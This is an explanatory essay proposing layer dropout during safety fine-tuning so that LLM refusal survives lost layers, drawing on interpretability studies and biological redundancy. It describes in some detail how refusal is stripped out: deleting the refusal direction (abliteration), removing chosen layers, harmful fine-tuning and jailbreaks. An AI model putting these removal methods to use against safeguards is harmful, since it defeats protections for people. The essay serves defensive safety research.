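# Layer dropout as a way to make safety behaviour redundant across a model's layers

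## The proposal and the terms needed to judge it

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, choosing each token by running numbers through a stack of layers. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a mid-sized open model often used in this field's experiments, has 32 layers. Layer dropout skips a random selection of layers at each training step, so that the network learns to work without any one of them. It dates from 2016, when it was called stochastic depth and was used to stabilise the training of very deep networks. Elhoushi, Pretko and colleagues (2026) report in *Don't Drop Dropout* that it has since largely disappeared from the pretraining of large language models.

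The proposal is to bring back layer dropout for safety training. Developers train chat models to refuse requests for help with serious harm. If layers drop out at random while a model learns to refuse, no single layer should become indispensable to refusing. Suppose that layer 13 initially contributes the most to refusals. On a training step that skips layer 13, the model fails to refuse, the training error is large, and the correction strengthens whatever the remaining layers can contribute to a refusal. After many steps that skip different layers, the ability to refuse should be spread across several layers.

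Sitting in several places is not quite enough. A behaviour is distributed when many components carry it, and redundant when some of those components can fail without loss of the behaviour. Imagine a model that refuses whenever its layers together push a "refuse" score to 1.0 or more. Four layers that each push by 0.3 reach 1.2, so refusal is distributed, but the loss of any one of them leaves 0.9 and the refusal is gone. Four layers that each push by 0.5 reach 2.0 and can spare two. (Real layers do not add up so neatly, because later ones read what earlier ones wrote.)

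Real models can resemble the first case. Earlier work had traced refusal to several internal features, but Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, found in four models that removing one feature made refusal collapse. They call such models fail-open, because a partial failure leads to compliance, and argue for fail-closed models, in which independent pathways keep the refusal going. Layer dropout would be one way to build fail-closed models. It is a separate question whether the backups would be near-copies or different mechanisms that can do the same job, which biologists call degeneracy.

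Safety behaviour may depend heavily on a few layers. In weight-transplantation experiments on two model families, *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) found that a small region, layers 8 to 11, accounted for a disproportionate share of refusal. How far this holds for other models is disputed.

### Inside a transformer layer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token, and each layer updates that vector by adding to it. In the simplified form that Elhoushi and colleagues use, which leaves out normalisation, layer $\ell$ does two things in order:

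$$Z_\ell = X_\ell + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(X_\ell), \qquad X_{\ell+1} = Z_\ell + \mathrm{FFN}_\ell(Z_\ell)$$

The running vector $X$ is the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds to it. After the last layer, an output step turns it into probabilities for the next token.

The first addition comes from attention, which carries information between tokens. Attention consists of parallel units called heads, and each head separately selects which earlier tokens to read and what to copy from them. Heads can suppress refusal as well as promote it. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) found that removing a small set of refusal-suppressing heads from reasoning models raised the refusal rate. So losing a component does not always make a model less safe.

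The second addition comes from the feed-forward part, which handles each token separately. It consists of neurons, each of which computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream, passes it through a simple nonlinear function, and adds a fixed pattern back to the stream in proportion to the result. A layer has thousands of neurons and dozens of heads, so dropping a whole layer is much coarser than dropping a single neuron or head.

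Because layers only add, skipping one is easy. $X_{\ell+1}$ equals $X_\ell$, and the next layer still receives a vector of the right size, though it may not be able to use it. Li and Harris (2026), in *SafeDepth*, built a system that skips layers token by token in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and replaces each skipped layer with a small trained adapter. Without the adapters, accuracy on grade-school maths problems fell from 66.64% to 4.02%. The underlying model had never been trained with layers missing, as it would be under layer dropout.

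### What safety fine-tuning does

A model first learns to predict a vast quantity of ordinary text, and then goes through further training on much smaller, chosen data. In the simplest kind of safety fine-tuning, that data consists of pairs: a harmful request $x$ and a refusal $y$. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss

$$L = -\sum_t \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

which is small when the model gives high probability to each token of the refusal, given the request and the tokens before it. Many developers add reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and a reward favours the acceptable ones.

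A model trained only on such pairs could lower its loss by refusing everything, so developers also include harmless requests with helpful answers. Coalson and Hong's training set has a typical mix of 5,000 harmful prompts paired with refusals and 4,700 harmless ones paired with answers. Of the harmless prompts, 200 come from XSTest, a collection of requests that look dangerous but aren't. The proposal would keep the data and the loss unchanged but skip random layers during training. It would need to skip layers on the harmless examples too, because otherwise the model could learn to refuse whenever layers are missing.

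### Depth across layers and depth across tokens

In most of the literature on "deep" safety, depth means how many tokens of the answer the model has already written, rather than position in the model's layers. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared safety-trained models with the pretrained models underneath them and found that the two differed mainly in the first few tokens of a reply. On a benchmark of 330 harmful instructions, Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. Such an opening prevented most harmful answers even from the pretrained model, which had no safety training. It gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions, but to only 2.1% when the experimenters started its reply with "I apologize, but I cannot".

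When Qi and colleagues started the chat model's reply with five tokens of a harmful answer, it continued harmfully in 42.1% of cases. With forty tokens, the rate was 57.0%. To fix this, they trained it on 256 harmful requests where, half the time, the reply began with 1 to 100 tokens of a harmful answer and then switched to a refusal. This reduced the two rates to 2.8% and 4.5%.

*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, AAAI 2026) proposes that this pattern arises because early tokens shape every later prediction and so receive a stronger training signal, which fades further into the answer. The paper's method penalises tokens that the pretrained model still favours more than the safety-trained model does. It cut the success rate of attacks that write the start of the reply from 90.1% to 14.8% on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but only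 from 85.9% to 44.3% on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct.

Depth across layers is a different axis, which concerns the computation behind each token, including the first. Azizi, Potraghloo and colleagues (2026) draw the same distinction in *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models*, where they hold the prompt and the token positions fixed and vary only how much computation each token gets. A model could be sound on one axis and weak on the other. For example, it might still refuse after losing any one layer, but stop refusing once someone else has written the first five tokens of its answer. Layer dropout shares a training idea with Qi and colleagues' method, which also puts the model into the failed state at random during training and teaches it to refuse from there.

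### Damage that a redundant refusal might survive

Skipping layers to save compute is the kind of damage most like what layer dropout simulates in training. Some systems skip layers that each token seems not to need, and others use early exit, which produces the answer from an intermediate layer. Designers tune these systems to preserve task performance, and safety can get worse without anyone noticing. On one set of harmful requests, Li and Harris found that full-depth Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave unsafe answers 8.33% of the time, while two layer-skipping versions of it did so 41.67% and 31.25% of the time.

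Pruning permanently removes parts of a trained model. Depth pruning removes whole layers, while finer kinds remove attention heads, neurons or single weights. People usually prune a model to make it smaller, not to remove its refusals.

Deliberate removal is different because anyone who holds a model's weights can look for the components that refusal depends on and remove exactly those. Researchers use the same method, called ablation, to learn what a behaviour depends on. One popular form, abliteration, deletes a direction in the residual stream along which refused harmful requests differ from harmless ones. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (2025) found that models whose safety training used a single ingredient were easy to neutralise this way, and that models with a combination of ingredients held up better. Random dropout prepares a network for random losses,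 but an attacker who has studied the network can remove several chosen parts at once. Abliteration deletes the direction in every layer, so no untouched layer is left to take over.

Adversarial prompts, or jailbreaks, do not change the model itself. *Exploring Jailbreak Vulnerability Across Depth-Based Dynamic Inference in Large Language Models* (Najmuldeen and Mousavi, 2026) divides them into token-level and prompt-level attacks. Token-level attacks search for strings of tokens that suppress refusal, often using the model's gradients, while prompt-level attacks work through meaning, for example by role-play. It is not obvious that spare layers would help against jailbreaks. The best argument that they might comes from Coalson and Hong, who ran six jailbreaks and found that all of them weakened the same internal refusal feature, by up to 83%. If a prompt works by suppressing one mechanism,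 a second mechanism that it does not suppress would still produce the refusal, but one prompt can suppress both if they respond to the same cue.

Further fine-tuning is probably the hardest case. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful question-and-answer pairs, and the share of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in six update steps. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026), harmful fine-tuning of five models cut the probability of opening with a refusal from 0.52–0.92 to 0.03–0.07. Fine-tuning can change the weights in every layer at once, so a backup in layer 20 is no safer than the original in layer 13. Storing weights at lower precision also affects weights throughout the model, though much more mildly. *Aligned but Fragile* (2026) lists it, along with random noise in weights and activations, among the simple disturbances that can undo standard safety training.

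### Four measures

The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer under a given attack. Harmful compliance is the share of harmful requests that receive real help, with or without an attack. Over-refusal is the refusal of harmless requests. The refusal gap, which Azizi and colleagues use as a main measure, combines the two refusal rates:

$$D = \Pr[\text{refuse} \mid \text{harmful}] - \Pr[\text{refuse} \mid \text{harmless}]$$

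Take two invented models and give each of them 100 harmful requests under some attack, and 100 harmless requests.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 100 | 90 |
| Harmful requests answered with real help | 0 | 10 |
| Harmless requests refused | 100 | 5 |
| Attack success rate | 0% | 10% |
| Over-refusal | 100% | 5% |
| Refusal gap | 0 | 0.85 |

Model A scores best on attack success alone. But it refuses everything, so it is useless, and its refusal gap is 0, the same as that of a model that never refuses. Judging by attack success alone is a particular risk with layer dropout, because refusing everything is an easy way for a network with missing layers to satisfy its safety training.

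The gap between refusal rates on harmful and harmless requests can also mislead if it is reported alone. A model that refuses 98% of harmful requests and 58% of harmless ones has a gap of 0.40, and so does a model that refuses 45% and 5%. Harmful compliance distinguishes the second model, which is dangerous, from the first, which is a nuisance.

A further difficulty is that damaged models may neither refuse nor help. Najmuldeen and Mousavi attacked Llama-3-8B at an early exit after layer 15 and succeeded on 4% of harmful requests, against 28% at full depth. The lower rate may reflect lost ability rather than greater safety, because the early exit scored only 0.310 on a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, where the full model scored 0.621 and guessing would give about 0.25. A pruned model can also give unsafe answers to harmful requests while refusing harmless ones. In Li and Harris's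 tests, Llama-3-8B-Instruct with 8 of its 32 layers deleted gave unsafe answers to 70.44% of one set of harmful requests, refused 76.80% of the harmless requests in XSTest, and solved 2.05% of the maths problems.

Subtracting the refusal rate from 100% therefore doesn't give the rate of harmful compliance. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) scored refusal and safety separately on 91,090 replies to harmful prompts, and the two scores disagreed on more than a tenth of them, mostly because a reply was safe but contained no recognisable refusal. Automatic judges also make mistakes by counting repetitive, on-topic nonsense as harmful help. To prevent this, Azizi and colleagues discard any reply in which more than a quarter of the three-word sequences repeat earlier ones, or in which more than 2% of neighbouring word pairs are the same word twice, and they report how many replies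 remain.

### The missing experiment

The direct test would be to fine-tune an ordinary transformer for safety with and without layer dropout, then remove layers from both versions and compare their refusal gaps and harmful compliance. Nobody appears to have published this test; searches of the preprint literature and the wider web in December 2026 found only related work.

The work closest to this proposal is by Azizi and colleagues, who trained refusal at randomly chosen depths in looped models, which apply one block of weights several times. Reducing the depth of a looped model means fewer passes through the same weights, whereas removing a layer from an ordinary model removes weights that exist nowhere else. *No Single Neuron of Failure* (2026) applied dropout to neurons during safety training, and *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) removed a refusal direction at random. *Layer-wise Alignment*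 (2024) examined early exits in the image-processing part of models that accept pictures, and proposed layer-by-layer safety training to protect them. Elhoushi and colleagues used plain layer dropout on ordinary transformers, in more than 2,400 training runs with models of up to 8.2 billion parameters, but their goals were lower loss, less training compute and faster output.

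## Backup copies and unlike mechanisms: what biology shows

Nobody has tested the proposal directly, so part of the case for it is an analogy with systems that survive the loss of parts, of which living things are the best studied. Deleting a gene from a yeast cell often has no visible effect. Biologists disagree about how much of this resilience comes from spare copies of the gene and how much from different mechanisms that can do the same job.

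Gerald Edelman and Joseph Gally drew this distinction in *Degeneracy and complexity in biological systems* (2001). They call it redundancy when identical elements perform the same function, and degeneracy when structurally different elements do. The classic case of degeneracy is the genetic code, in which several different codons (three-letter sequences of DNA) can specify the same amino acid, as *Brain's Best Kept Secret* (2023) points out.

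Albert, DasGupta and colleagues (2011) note in *A New Computationally Efficient Measure of Topological Redundancy of Biological and Social Networks* that some researchers use the two words interchangeably, and that others call related genes redundant if one can back up the other. Below, "copies" means redundancy in Edelman and Gally's narrow sense, and "redundant" keeps its earlier, wider meaning.

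Identical parts share the same weaknesses, so a poison that blocks one copy of an enzyme will also block the other. It might not block an enzyme that does the same job but has a different structure.

### Measuring the two

Giulio Tononi, Olaf Sporns and Edelman turned both ideas into quantities in *Measures of degeneracy and redundancy in biological networks* (1999). They used mutual information, which gives in bits how much one variable reveals about another. Take a system $X$ of $n$ elements with an output $O$. Inject random noise into a set $A$ of the elements, leave the others alone, and calculate how much of that noise shows up in the output. The result is $MI^P(A;O)$. Redundancy is then

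$$R = \sum_{j=1}^{n} MI^P(X_j;O) - MI^P(X;O)$$

that is, the information that the elements carry one at a time, minus what they carry together. It is zero when every element has a separate effect. Degeneracy compares sets of every size, here in the version that Kocaoglu and Alexander (2022), in *Degeneracy measures in biologically plausible random Boolean networks*, use:

$$D = \sum_{k=1}^{n}\left[\left\langle MI^P(X^k_j;O)\right\rangle - \frac{k}{n}\,MI^P(X;O)\right]$$

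The angle brackets denote an average over all sets of $k$ elements. If the elements had entirely separate effects, a set containing half of them would carry half of the information on average. When effects overlap, small sets carry more than their share, and $D$ is the sum of this surplus.

In a small worked example, six light switches control some lamps, and flipping a switch reverses every lamp connected to it. Noise comes from tossing a coin for each switch in the chosen set to decide whether to flip it. In the first arrangement, each switch controls its own lamp. In the second, all six control the same lamp. The third has three lamps, where three switches each control a different lamp and the other three each control a different pair.

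| Arrangement | Information from all six switches | $R$ | $D$ | Switches that can always fail without loss of control over any lamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six separate lamps | 6 bits | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One shared lamp | 1 bit | 5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| Three lamps, overlapping switches | 3 bits | 3 | 4.3 | 2 |

In the third arrangement, one switch carries 1 bit and any two carry 2. Three carry 2.8 on average, because in 4 of the 20 possible trios one switch only repeats what the other two can do together. Four or more carry the full 3 bits. Subtracting the proportional shares of 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5 and 3 from these values and adding up the differences gives 4.3. The copies survive more losses, but all six control only one lamp. The overlapping switches control three lamps and still do so after any two switches are lost. For example, if the switch for lamp 1 is lost, flipping lamp 2 and then lamps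 1 and 2 together has the same effect.

The six copies still score 2.5 on degeneracy. The measure depends only on the parts' effects on the output, so a positive score doesn't prove that the parts are different.

Kocaoglu and Alexander found further problems when they applied the measure to simulated gene networks of ten on-off nodes. Cutting connections raised the score, apparently because a disconnected node never changes and the measure does not distinguish a dead node from a very stable one. When they made every node occasionally flip at random, cutting connections lowered the score, as it should. Some individual networks had negative scores, whose biological meaning is unclear. The measure also becomes impossible to compute for larger systems. A network of 100 such nodes has $2^{100}$ states, and they estimate that an accurate calculation would need a simulation of about $10^{30}$ steps.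 Even if each layer of a 32-layer language model counted as one element, there would be about 4.3 billion sets of layers to disturb, so calculating the score for a real model would require sampling them.

Albert and colleagues avoid the problem by looking only at wiring. They remove as many connections as possible while keeping a route of the same sign between any two nodes that had one, where the sign is whether the first node promotes or suppresses the second. They define redundancy as the share of connections removed. This works for networks with thousands of nodes, but it would be of little use for a transformer. Each layer can use the output of every earlier layer, which makes 496 connections among 32 layers, and a chain of 31 would still link each layer to all later ones. If all the connections count as positive, the redundancy is 0.94 whether the model refuses every request or none.

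*Degeneracy and Redundancy in Active Inference* (Sajid, Parr and colleagues, 2020) offers rival definitions, based on a theory in which the brain continually updates its beliefs about the causes of its sensations. It defines degeneracy as the uncertainty (entropy) of those beliefs and redundancy as the complexity incurred in forming them. On this account, a system should keep redundancy low while maintaining degeneracy, so calling a system "highly redundant" can be praise or criticism depending on the author.

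### Deleted genes in yeast

Genes offer the most direct comparison between backup copies and unlike mechanisms, because genomes contain many duplicated genes and biologists can delete genes one at a time. *Role of duplicate genes in genetic robustness against null mutations* (Gu, Steinmetz and colleagues, 2003) analysed the fitness of a nearly complete collection of yeast strains, each lacking one gene, and compared genes that have a duplicate elsewhere in the genome with genes that don't.

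Losing a duplicated gene was significantly more likely to be harmless than losing a single-copy gene. Compensation was more frequent when the two copies had more similar sequences, and losing the more active copy was more likely to do severe damage. We would expect these patterns if duplicates stand in for each other. Gu and colleagues estimated that duplicates explain at least a quarter of the deletions that had no visible effect.

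Wagner's *Distributed robustness versus redundancy as causes of mutational robustness* (2005) compares gene duplication with "distributed robustness", in which many different parts contribute to a function. Drawing on large-scale deletion studies and evidence that duplicated genes drift apart in function, Wagner concludes that distributed robustness matters as much as duplication or more. The estimate from Gu and colleagues is compatible with this, but "at least a quarter" is a minimum and doesn't assign the rest to alternative pathways.

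Some of the rest may involve no compensation. Losing a gene can be harmless because the yeast did not need it under the test conditions. Experiments that remove layers from a language model have the same ambiguity. If a model still refuses without layer 20, another layer may have taken over, or layer 20 may never have contributed to refusal. Removing several layers together helps to distinguish the two cases. If the model still refuses after losing either layer 13 or layer 20, but stops refusing after losing both, then each layer can compensate for the loss of the other.

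### One rhythm from many circuits

A small circuit of nerve cells in crabs and lobsters produces the pyloric rhythm, which drives part of the stomach. One cell and two others electrically coupled to it set the pace, and two other types of cell then fire in turn. In *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters* (2004), Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder used computer models of this circuit to show that very different settings of the cells and their connections can produce almost the same rhythm. According to *Brain's Best Kept Secret*, recordings from real animals also show the same rhythm even though the underlying circuits vary.

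*When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* (2026) describes a set of model circuits that had to match the timing of the biological rhythm closely. All of them had the same firing order, yet 7 of the 15 parameters varied across more than 94% of their allowed range.

*Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* (2022) explains that many settings of a circuit lead to the same output, largely because the circuit has far more adjustable properties than its output has features. The differences between these settings stay hidden until something disturbs the circuit. The kind of disturbance also matters. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* (2025) found that a model of the circuit tolerated changes to the connections between cells better than changes to the cells themselves.

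Language models also have far more parameters than their refusal rates can determine, so two models could refuse the same requests through different internal mechanisms and then respond quite differently to losing a layer. Ordinary safety tests wouldn't reveal this difference.

But the circuit studies are weaker evidence for backups than they first appear, because they show that different animals can have different solutions, not that any one animal has a second solution it can switch to when the first fails. Ten training runs could likewise produce ten models that each refuse in a different way and each have a single point of failure. An attack tuned to one of those models might then fail on another, which is useful, but it isn't the fail-closed design that Coalson and Hong argue for.

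### Why copies disappear

Two exact copies of a gene can cover for each other so well that natural selection does not keep both working. Suppose a mutation ruins one copy. The organism lives and reproduces as before, so natural selection does not remove the mutation. Its descendants inherit one working copy and one broken one, which leaves them with no backup if a second mutation ruins the working copy.

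*The Cellular Robustness by Genetic Redundancy in Budding Yeast* (2010) describes what usually happens after a gene is duplicated. The two copies are fully interchangeable for a short time, and then most duplicates decay. Those that persist have usually diverged, either because they split the original gene's jobs between them or because one gained a new job. Selection then preserves each gene for the work that only it does, and any remaining overlap is a by-product.

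It is therefore puzzling that surviving duplicates so often still compensate for each other, as the same paper reports. *Mechanisms of mutational robustness in transcriptional regulation* (2015) lists three possible origins for resistance to mutations: an adaptation to mutations themselves, a by-product of some other adaptation, or a result of physics and chance that selection never favoured. Lehner (2010), in *Genes Confer Similar Robustness to Environmental, Stochastic, and Genetic Perturbations in Yeast*, supports the by-product explanation. Across all of yeast's nonessential genes, those that protected cells against environmental changes or random fluctuations also protected them against mutations, about equally well. Environments change constantly, so selection for coping with those changes could maintain backups that also compensate for a lost gene.

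The backup copies suggest that safety training must include some condition in which a missing backup does harm. Layer dropout would create that condition by making layers fail during training. Lehner's result suggests that other kinds of variation in training might produce some of the same protection as a side effect, though evidence from yeast can't establish that for neural networks.

### Robustness and adaptability

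Robustness may help a population adapt by letting it accumulate harmless genetic differences. A single mutation can then give different members different new traits. This is a standard reply to the objection that robustness limits adaptability because a system unaffected by most changes should also be unaffected by the useful ones.

Whitacre and Bender (2009), in *Degeneracy*, tested whether this works equally well for both kinds of backup. In their simulations, systems built purely from copies had very little capacity to evolve, while degenerate systems had far more. The difference depended on how each system achieved its robustness, not on how many harmless variants it had available or how those variants were connected.

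Their *Networked buffering* (2010) looks at why unlike parts might also be better at surviving damage. For example, a team might have four workers: Ann can do jobs 1 and 2, Bob 2 and 3, Cem 3 and 4, and Dee only job 1. If Dee leaves, Ann can move from job 2 to job 1, Bob can move from 3 to 2, and Cem, who had time to spare on job 4, can cover job 3. Cem's spare time makes up for Dee's absence even though Cem can't do job 1. If each job instead had its own identical workers who could do only that job, spare time on job 4 wouldn't help with job 1.

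The simulations used model proteins in place of workers. When the experimenters allowed only proteins directly related to the lost function to change what they did, the degenerate systems were no more robust than systems of copies. In these models, the advantage of unlike parts came from the chain of reassignments, so unlike parts are not automatically better than copies.

This evidence comes from idealised models that are either purely redundant or purely degenerate, whereas real organisms mix the two. In *Degeneracy: a link between evolvability, robustness and complexity in biological systems* (2010), Whitacre makes the broader case for degeneracy and recommends it to engineers, but says that some of the claims still need validation. Adaptability also has both benefits and drawbacks for safety. Evolution benefits when new behaviour is easy to reach, but a developer who has taught a model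 to refuse wants some of that behaviour to be hard to change.

### Failures with a shared cause

The value of any backup depends on whether it fails at the same time as the thing it backs up. Suppose that a model has three mechanisms, that any one of them is enough to produce a refusal, and that each fails on 10% of harmful requests. If the failures are independent, all three fail together with probability

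$$0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.001$$

or one request in a thousand. Now suppose that a fifth of each mechanism's failures come from a common cause that disables all three. The common cause strikes with probability $0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.02$. On the remaining 98% of requests, each mechanism fails separately with probability $0.08/0.98 \approx 0.082$, which keeps its total failure rate at 10%. The probability that all three fail is then

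$$0.02 + 0.98 \times 0.082^3 \approx 0.0205$$

which is about twenty times the first figure. Adding more mechanisms of the same kind hardly helps:

| Number of mechanisms | All fail, if independent | All fail, if a fifth of failures are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.027 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.0205 |
| 10 | 0.0000000001 | 0.0200 |

Increasing the number of mechanisms from three to ten lowers the risk from 2.05% to 2.00%. Keeping three mechanisms but cutting the shared fraction from a fifth to a twentieth lowers it to about 0.6%. This is the best argument for preferring unlike mechanisms to copies, provided the unlike mechanisms have different weaknesses.

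A recent experiment shows that identical copies of a gene can fail almost independently. *A direct experimental test of Ohno's hypothesis* (2025) put either one or two copies of a gene for a fluorescent protein into cells and mutated the DNA at random. The glow disappeared in 73.7% of the single-copy variants and 59% of the double-copy ones. The double-copy figure would have been about 55% if the copies had failed independently, and 73.7% if they had always failed together. The failures were mostly separate because random mutations hit each copy in different places. A chemical that disabled the protein would presumably have stopped the glow equally in single-copy and double-copy cells.

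Jailbreaks resemble the chemical more than the mutations, because one prompt can suppress every mechanism that responds to the same cue, even when the mechanisms are in different layers.

### From organisms to trained networks

The arithmetic of shared failures and the caution about deletion experiments that show no effect apply to any system with backups, including a neural network. The explanation for why copies disappear applies less well to neural networks, because training works differently from evolution.

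Natural selection acts on a population and can only keep or discard the variants that random mutation produces. Gradient descent, the usual method of training neural networks, works on a single network. It calculates how a small change to each weight would alter the loss, then changes all the weights at once in the direction that lowers it. A backup in a network might last longer than a spare gene, because unused genes decay as mutations accumulate, while unused weights don't undergo steady random damage. However, training on other tasks may overwrite unused weights, and many training methods also shrink weights slightly at each step.

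Getting a backup in the first place may be harder. In evolution, a single accident can create one by duplicating a whole gene, but ordinary training has no comparable step. If one mechanism already makes refusal almost certain, the loss is close to zero, so the updates that could build a second mechanism are also close to zero.

Organisms can also reorganise after an injury, as the proteins do in Whitacre and Bender's models. But a language model's weights are normally fixed once training ends. Its later layers can respond to a change in their input from the residual stream, but only in ways learned in training. Any chain of reassignments would have to happen while the model computes a single answer.

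The largest difference is that an attacker can choose which layers to damage. Parasites do exploit particular weaknesses of their hosts, but the studies described here used single-gene deletions, random mutations or altered settings, and nobody was searching for the worst combination. If a 32-layer model's refusals survive unless three particular layers are all missing, removing three layers at random would hit those three once in 4,960 attempts on average, while an attacker who knows which layers matter needs only one attempt.

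## Where refusal sits in ordinary models and what removing layers does to it

An attacker who wants to disable refusal by removing a few layers first has to know which ones. Researchers have looked for those layers in several ways and reached conflicting answers, from the second layer of one model to the last third of another. Other experiments delete layers and measure how often the model still refuses. Ordinary models already tolerate some missing layers, so these experiments provide a baseline that layer dropout would have to improve on.

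### The refusal direction

Much of this research uses the refusal direction, which is a difference between two averages. An experimenter gives a model a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, and records the vector in the residual stream at one layer and one token position, just before the answer begins. Averaging the vectors within each set and subtracting gives

$$r = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{t \in H} x(t) - \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{t \in B} x(t)$$

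where $H$ is the set of harmful requests, $B$ is the set of harmless ones, and $x(t)$ is the vector for request $t$. Features that both sets share, such as being an instruction in English, largely cancel out. What remains is whatever distinguishes the harmful requests on average.

To delete the direction, the experimenter scales $r$ to length 1, which gives $\hat r$, and subtracts each vector's component along it:

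$$x' = x - (\hat r \cdot x)\,\hat r$$

Suppose the stream held only two numbers per token, and the averages were (4, 3) for harmful requests and (1, −1) for harmless ones. Then $r$ is (3, 4), its length is 5, and $\hat r$ is (0.6, 0.8). The vector (5, 5) has a component of 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7 along $\hat r$. Subtracting 7 times $\hat r$ leaves (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along $\hat r$. Real vectors have thousands of numbers, so deleting one direction leaves most of their content intact.

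In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found a direction in the activations of each of 13 open chat models that controlled refusal. Deleting it largely stopped refusals, and adding it made the models refuse harmless requests. To find it, they calculated candidate directions at every layer and at several token positions, using 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests, and kept the candidate that worked best.

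This doesn't show which layers produce refusal, because the experimenters deleted the direction at every layer. The layer where they found the best candidate direction is also only weak evidence. The residual stream carries every addition forward, so a direction measured at layer 15 may have come from layer 6.

### Three searches and three locations

*Localizing Safety Alignment*, the weight-transplantation study from August 2026, found evidence that refusal sits in layers 8 to 11. The experimenters took a safety-trained model and an unaligned model with the same architecture, copied selected weights from the first into the second, and counted how many requests the second model then refused. The fullest results are for RealSafe-R1-7B, which has 28 layers. The experimenters used 100 harmful requests that this model refuses and its unaligned counterpart answers, and 100 harmless requests chosen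 in a similar way to reveal over-refusal.

| Weights copied into the unaligned model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, all layers | 8 | 2 |
| Feed-forward, all layers | 61 | 33 |
| Feed-forward, layers 8–11 only | 13 | 1 |
| Both, first half of the layers | 24 | 4 |
| Both, second half of the layers | 44 | 7 |

The difference between feed-forward and attention weights is large, but the evidence for singling out layers 8 to 11 is weaker. They restored more refusals than any other block of four layers, but layers 20 to 23 came close with 11, and the second half of the model restored nearly twice as many as the first. Most refusals needed several blocks in combination. When the experimenters added feed-forward blocks one at a time, each time choosing the one that helped most, the number of restored refusals rose from 13 to 29, 42, 52, 54 and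 64, then fell to 61 with the last block.

The pattern was different in the second pair of models, built on Llama-3.1-8B, where the first half of the layers restored 18 of 30 refusals on one benchmark and the second half restored none. Layers 8 to 11 were the first choice in all six searches (two pairs of models, three benchmarks each), but in this pair their feed-forward weights restored only 2, 0 and 1 refusals out of 30. Two of the searches began with ties on refusals, which the experimenters broke by counting other safe answers.

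In *SoK*, a causal analysis from December 2025, Zhao, Li and Sun located the critical layers earlier in the network. They removed runs of consecutive layers from three chat models and gave them harmful requests that the intact models refused. They scored each layer by the share of requests for which removing a run that included it produced a harmful answer. In Llama-2-7B, which has 32 layers, layer 2 scored highest, at about 0.76. Scores dropped sharply over the next three layers and were near zero after layer 13.

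*Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) points to the middle and deep layers. It used sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that re-express the residual stream as many features, only a few of which are active at a time. In Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, the features for safe and unsafe answers were hard to tell apart in layers 0 to 6 and began to diverge in layers 7 to 14. The features separated almost completely in layers 15 to 23, and less clearly in the last two.

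### How the methods could produce the disagreement

The three studies measured different things, as well as using different models. A transplant can only reveal weights that safety training changed, but a layer can be essential to refusal without storing anything that safety training added. Suppose that layer 2 learned during pretraining to detect words connected with weapons, and that safety training did not change it. Both models in a pair would then have the same layer 2, so copying it across would restore no refusals. Deleting it from the safety-trained model could still stop refusals, because later layers rely on its output.

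Deletion has its own bias towards early layers, since every later layer receives the altered stream. Zhao and colleagues also counted a request as unlocked if removing any run of layers led to a harmful answer. By that measure they unlocked 92.8% of requests in Llama-2-7B, 91.4% in Qwen2.5-7B and 92.6% in Llama-3.1-8B. With many runs to try, this criterion can give a high total even when each removal does little. If 30 different removals each unlocked a random 8% of requests, about 92% would be unlocked by at least one of them. The peak at layer 2 makes pure chance unlikely, but the totals are better evidence of how vulnerable the models are to a search than of the importance of any one location.

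Early layers seem to matter much more than later ones when researchers delete layers from Llama-2-7B, but only slightly more in a different intervention from the same paper. The experimenters pushed the stream from the average for harmful requests towards the average for harmless ones, by half the stream's own length. The model gave harmful answers to 66.8% of requests when they did this only in layers 2 to 8, compared with 58.4% for layers 12 to 18 and 54.8% for layers 22 to 28.

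The autoencoder result shows where safe and unsafe answers are easy to tell apart. Wang and colleagues compared the answers themselves, so the separation may partly reflect what the answers were about rather than a decision to refuse. They also used the features to set the initial values of a small trainable add-on for safety training, and tried this with features from different layers. With features from layer 5 alone, the model answered safely 95.4% of the time, the same as with layer 15 and slightly less than with layer 20 (96.2%). With ordinary random initial values, the rate was 87.6%. Layer 5 was almost as useful for training as the deep layers, even though safe and unsafe answers hardly separated in that region.

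Azizi and colleagues provide the clearest reconciliation, because they measured two things at several depths of one ordinary model, the 28-layer Qwen3-1.7B. The first was how well a simple classifier reading the stream could tell harmful requests from harmless ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The second was the cosine similarity between the refusal direction at that depth and the one after the last layer, which is 0 for perpendicular directions and 1 for identical ones.

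| Layers completed | 7 | 14 | 21 | 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier score for harmfulness | 0.878 | 0.975 | 0.978 | 0.967 |
| Similarity to the final refusal direction | 0.042 | 0.115 | 0.531 | 1.000 |

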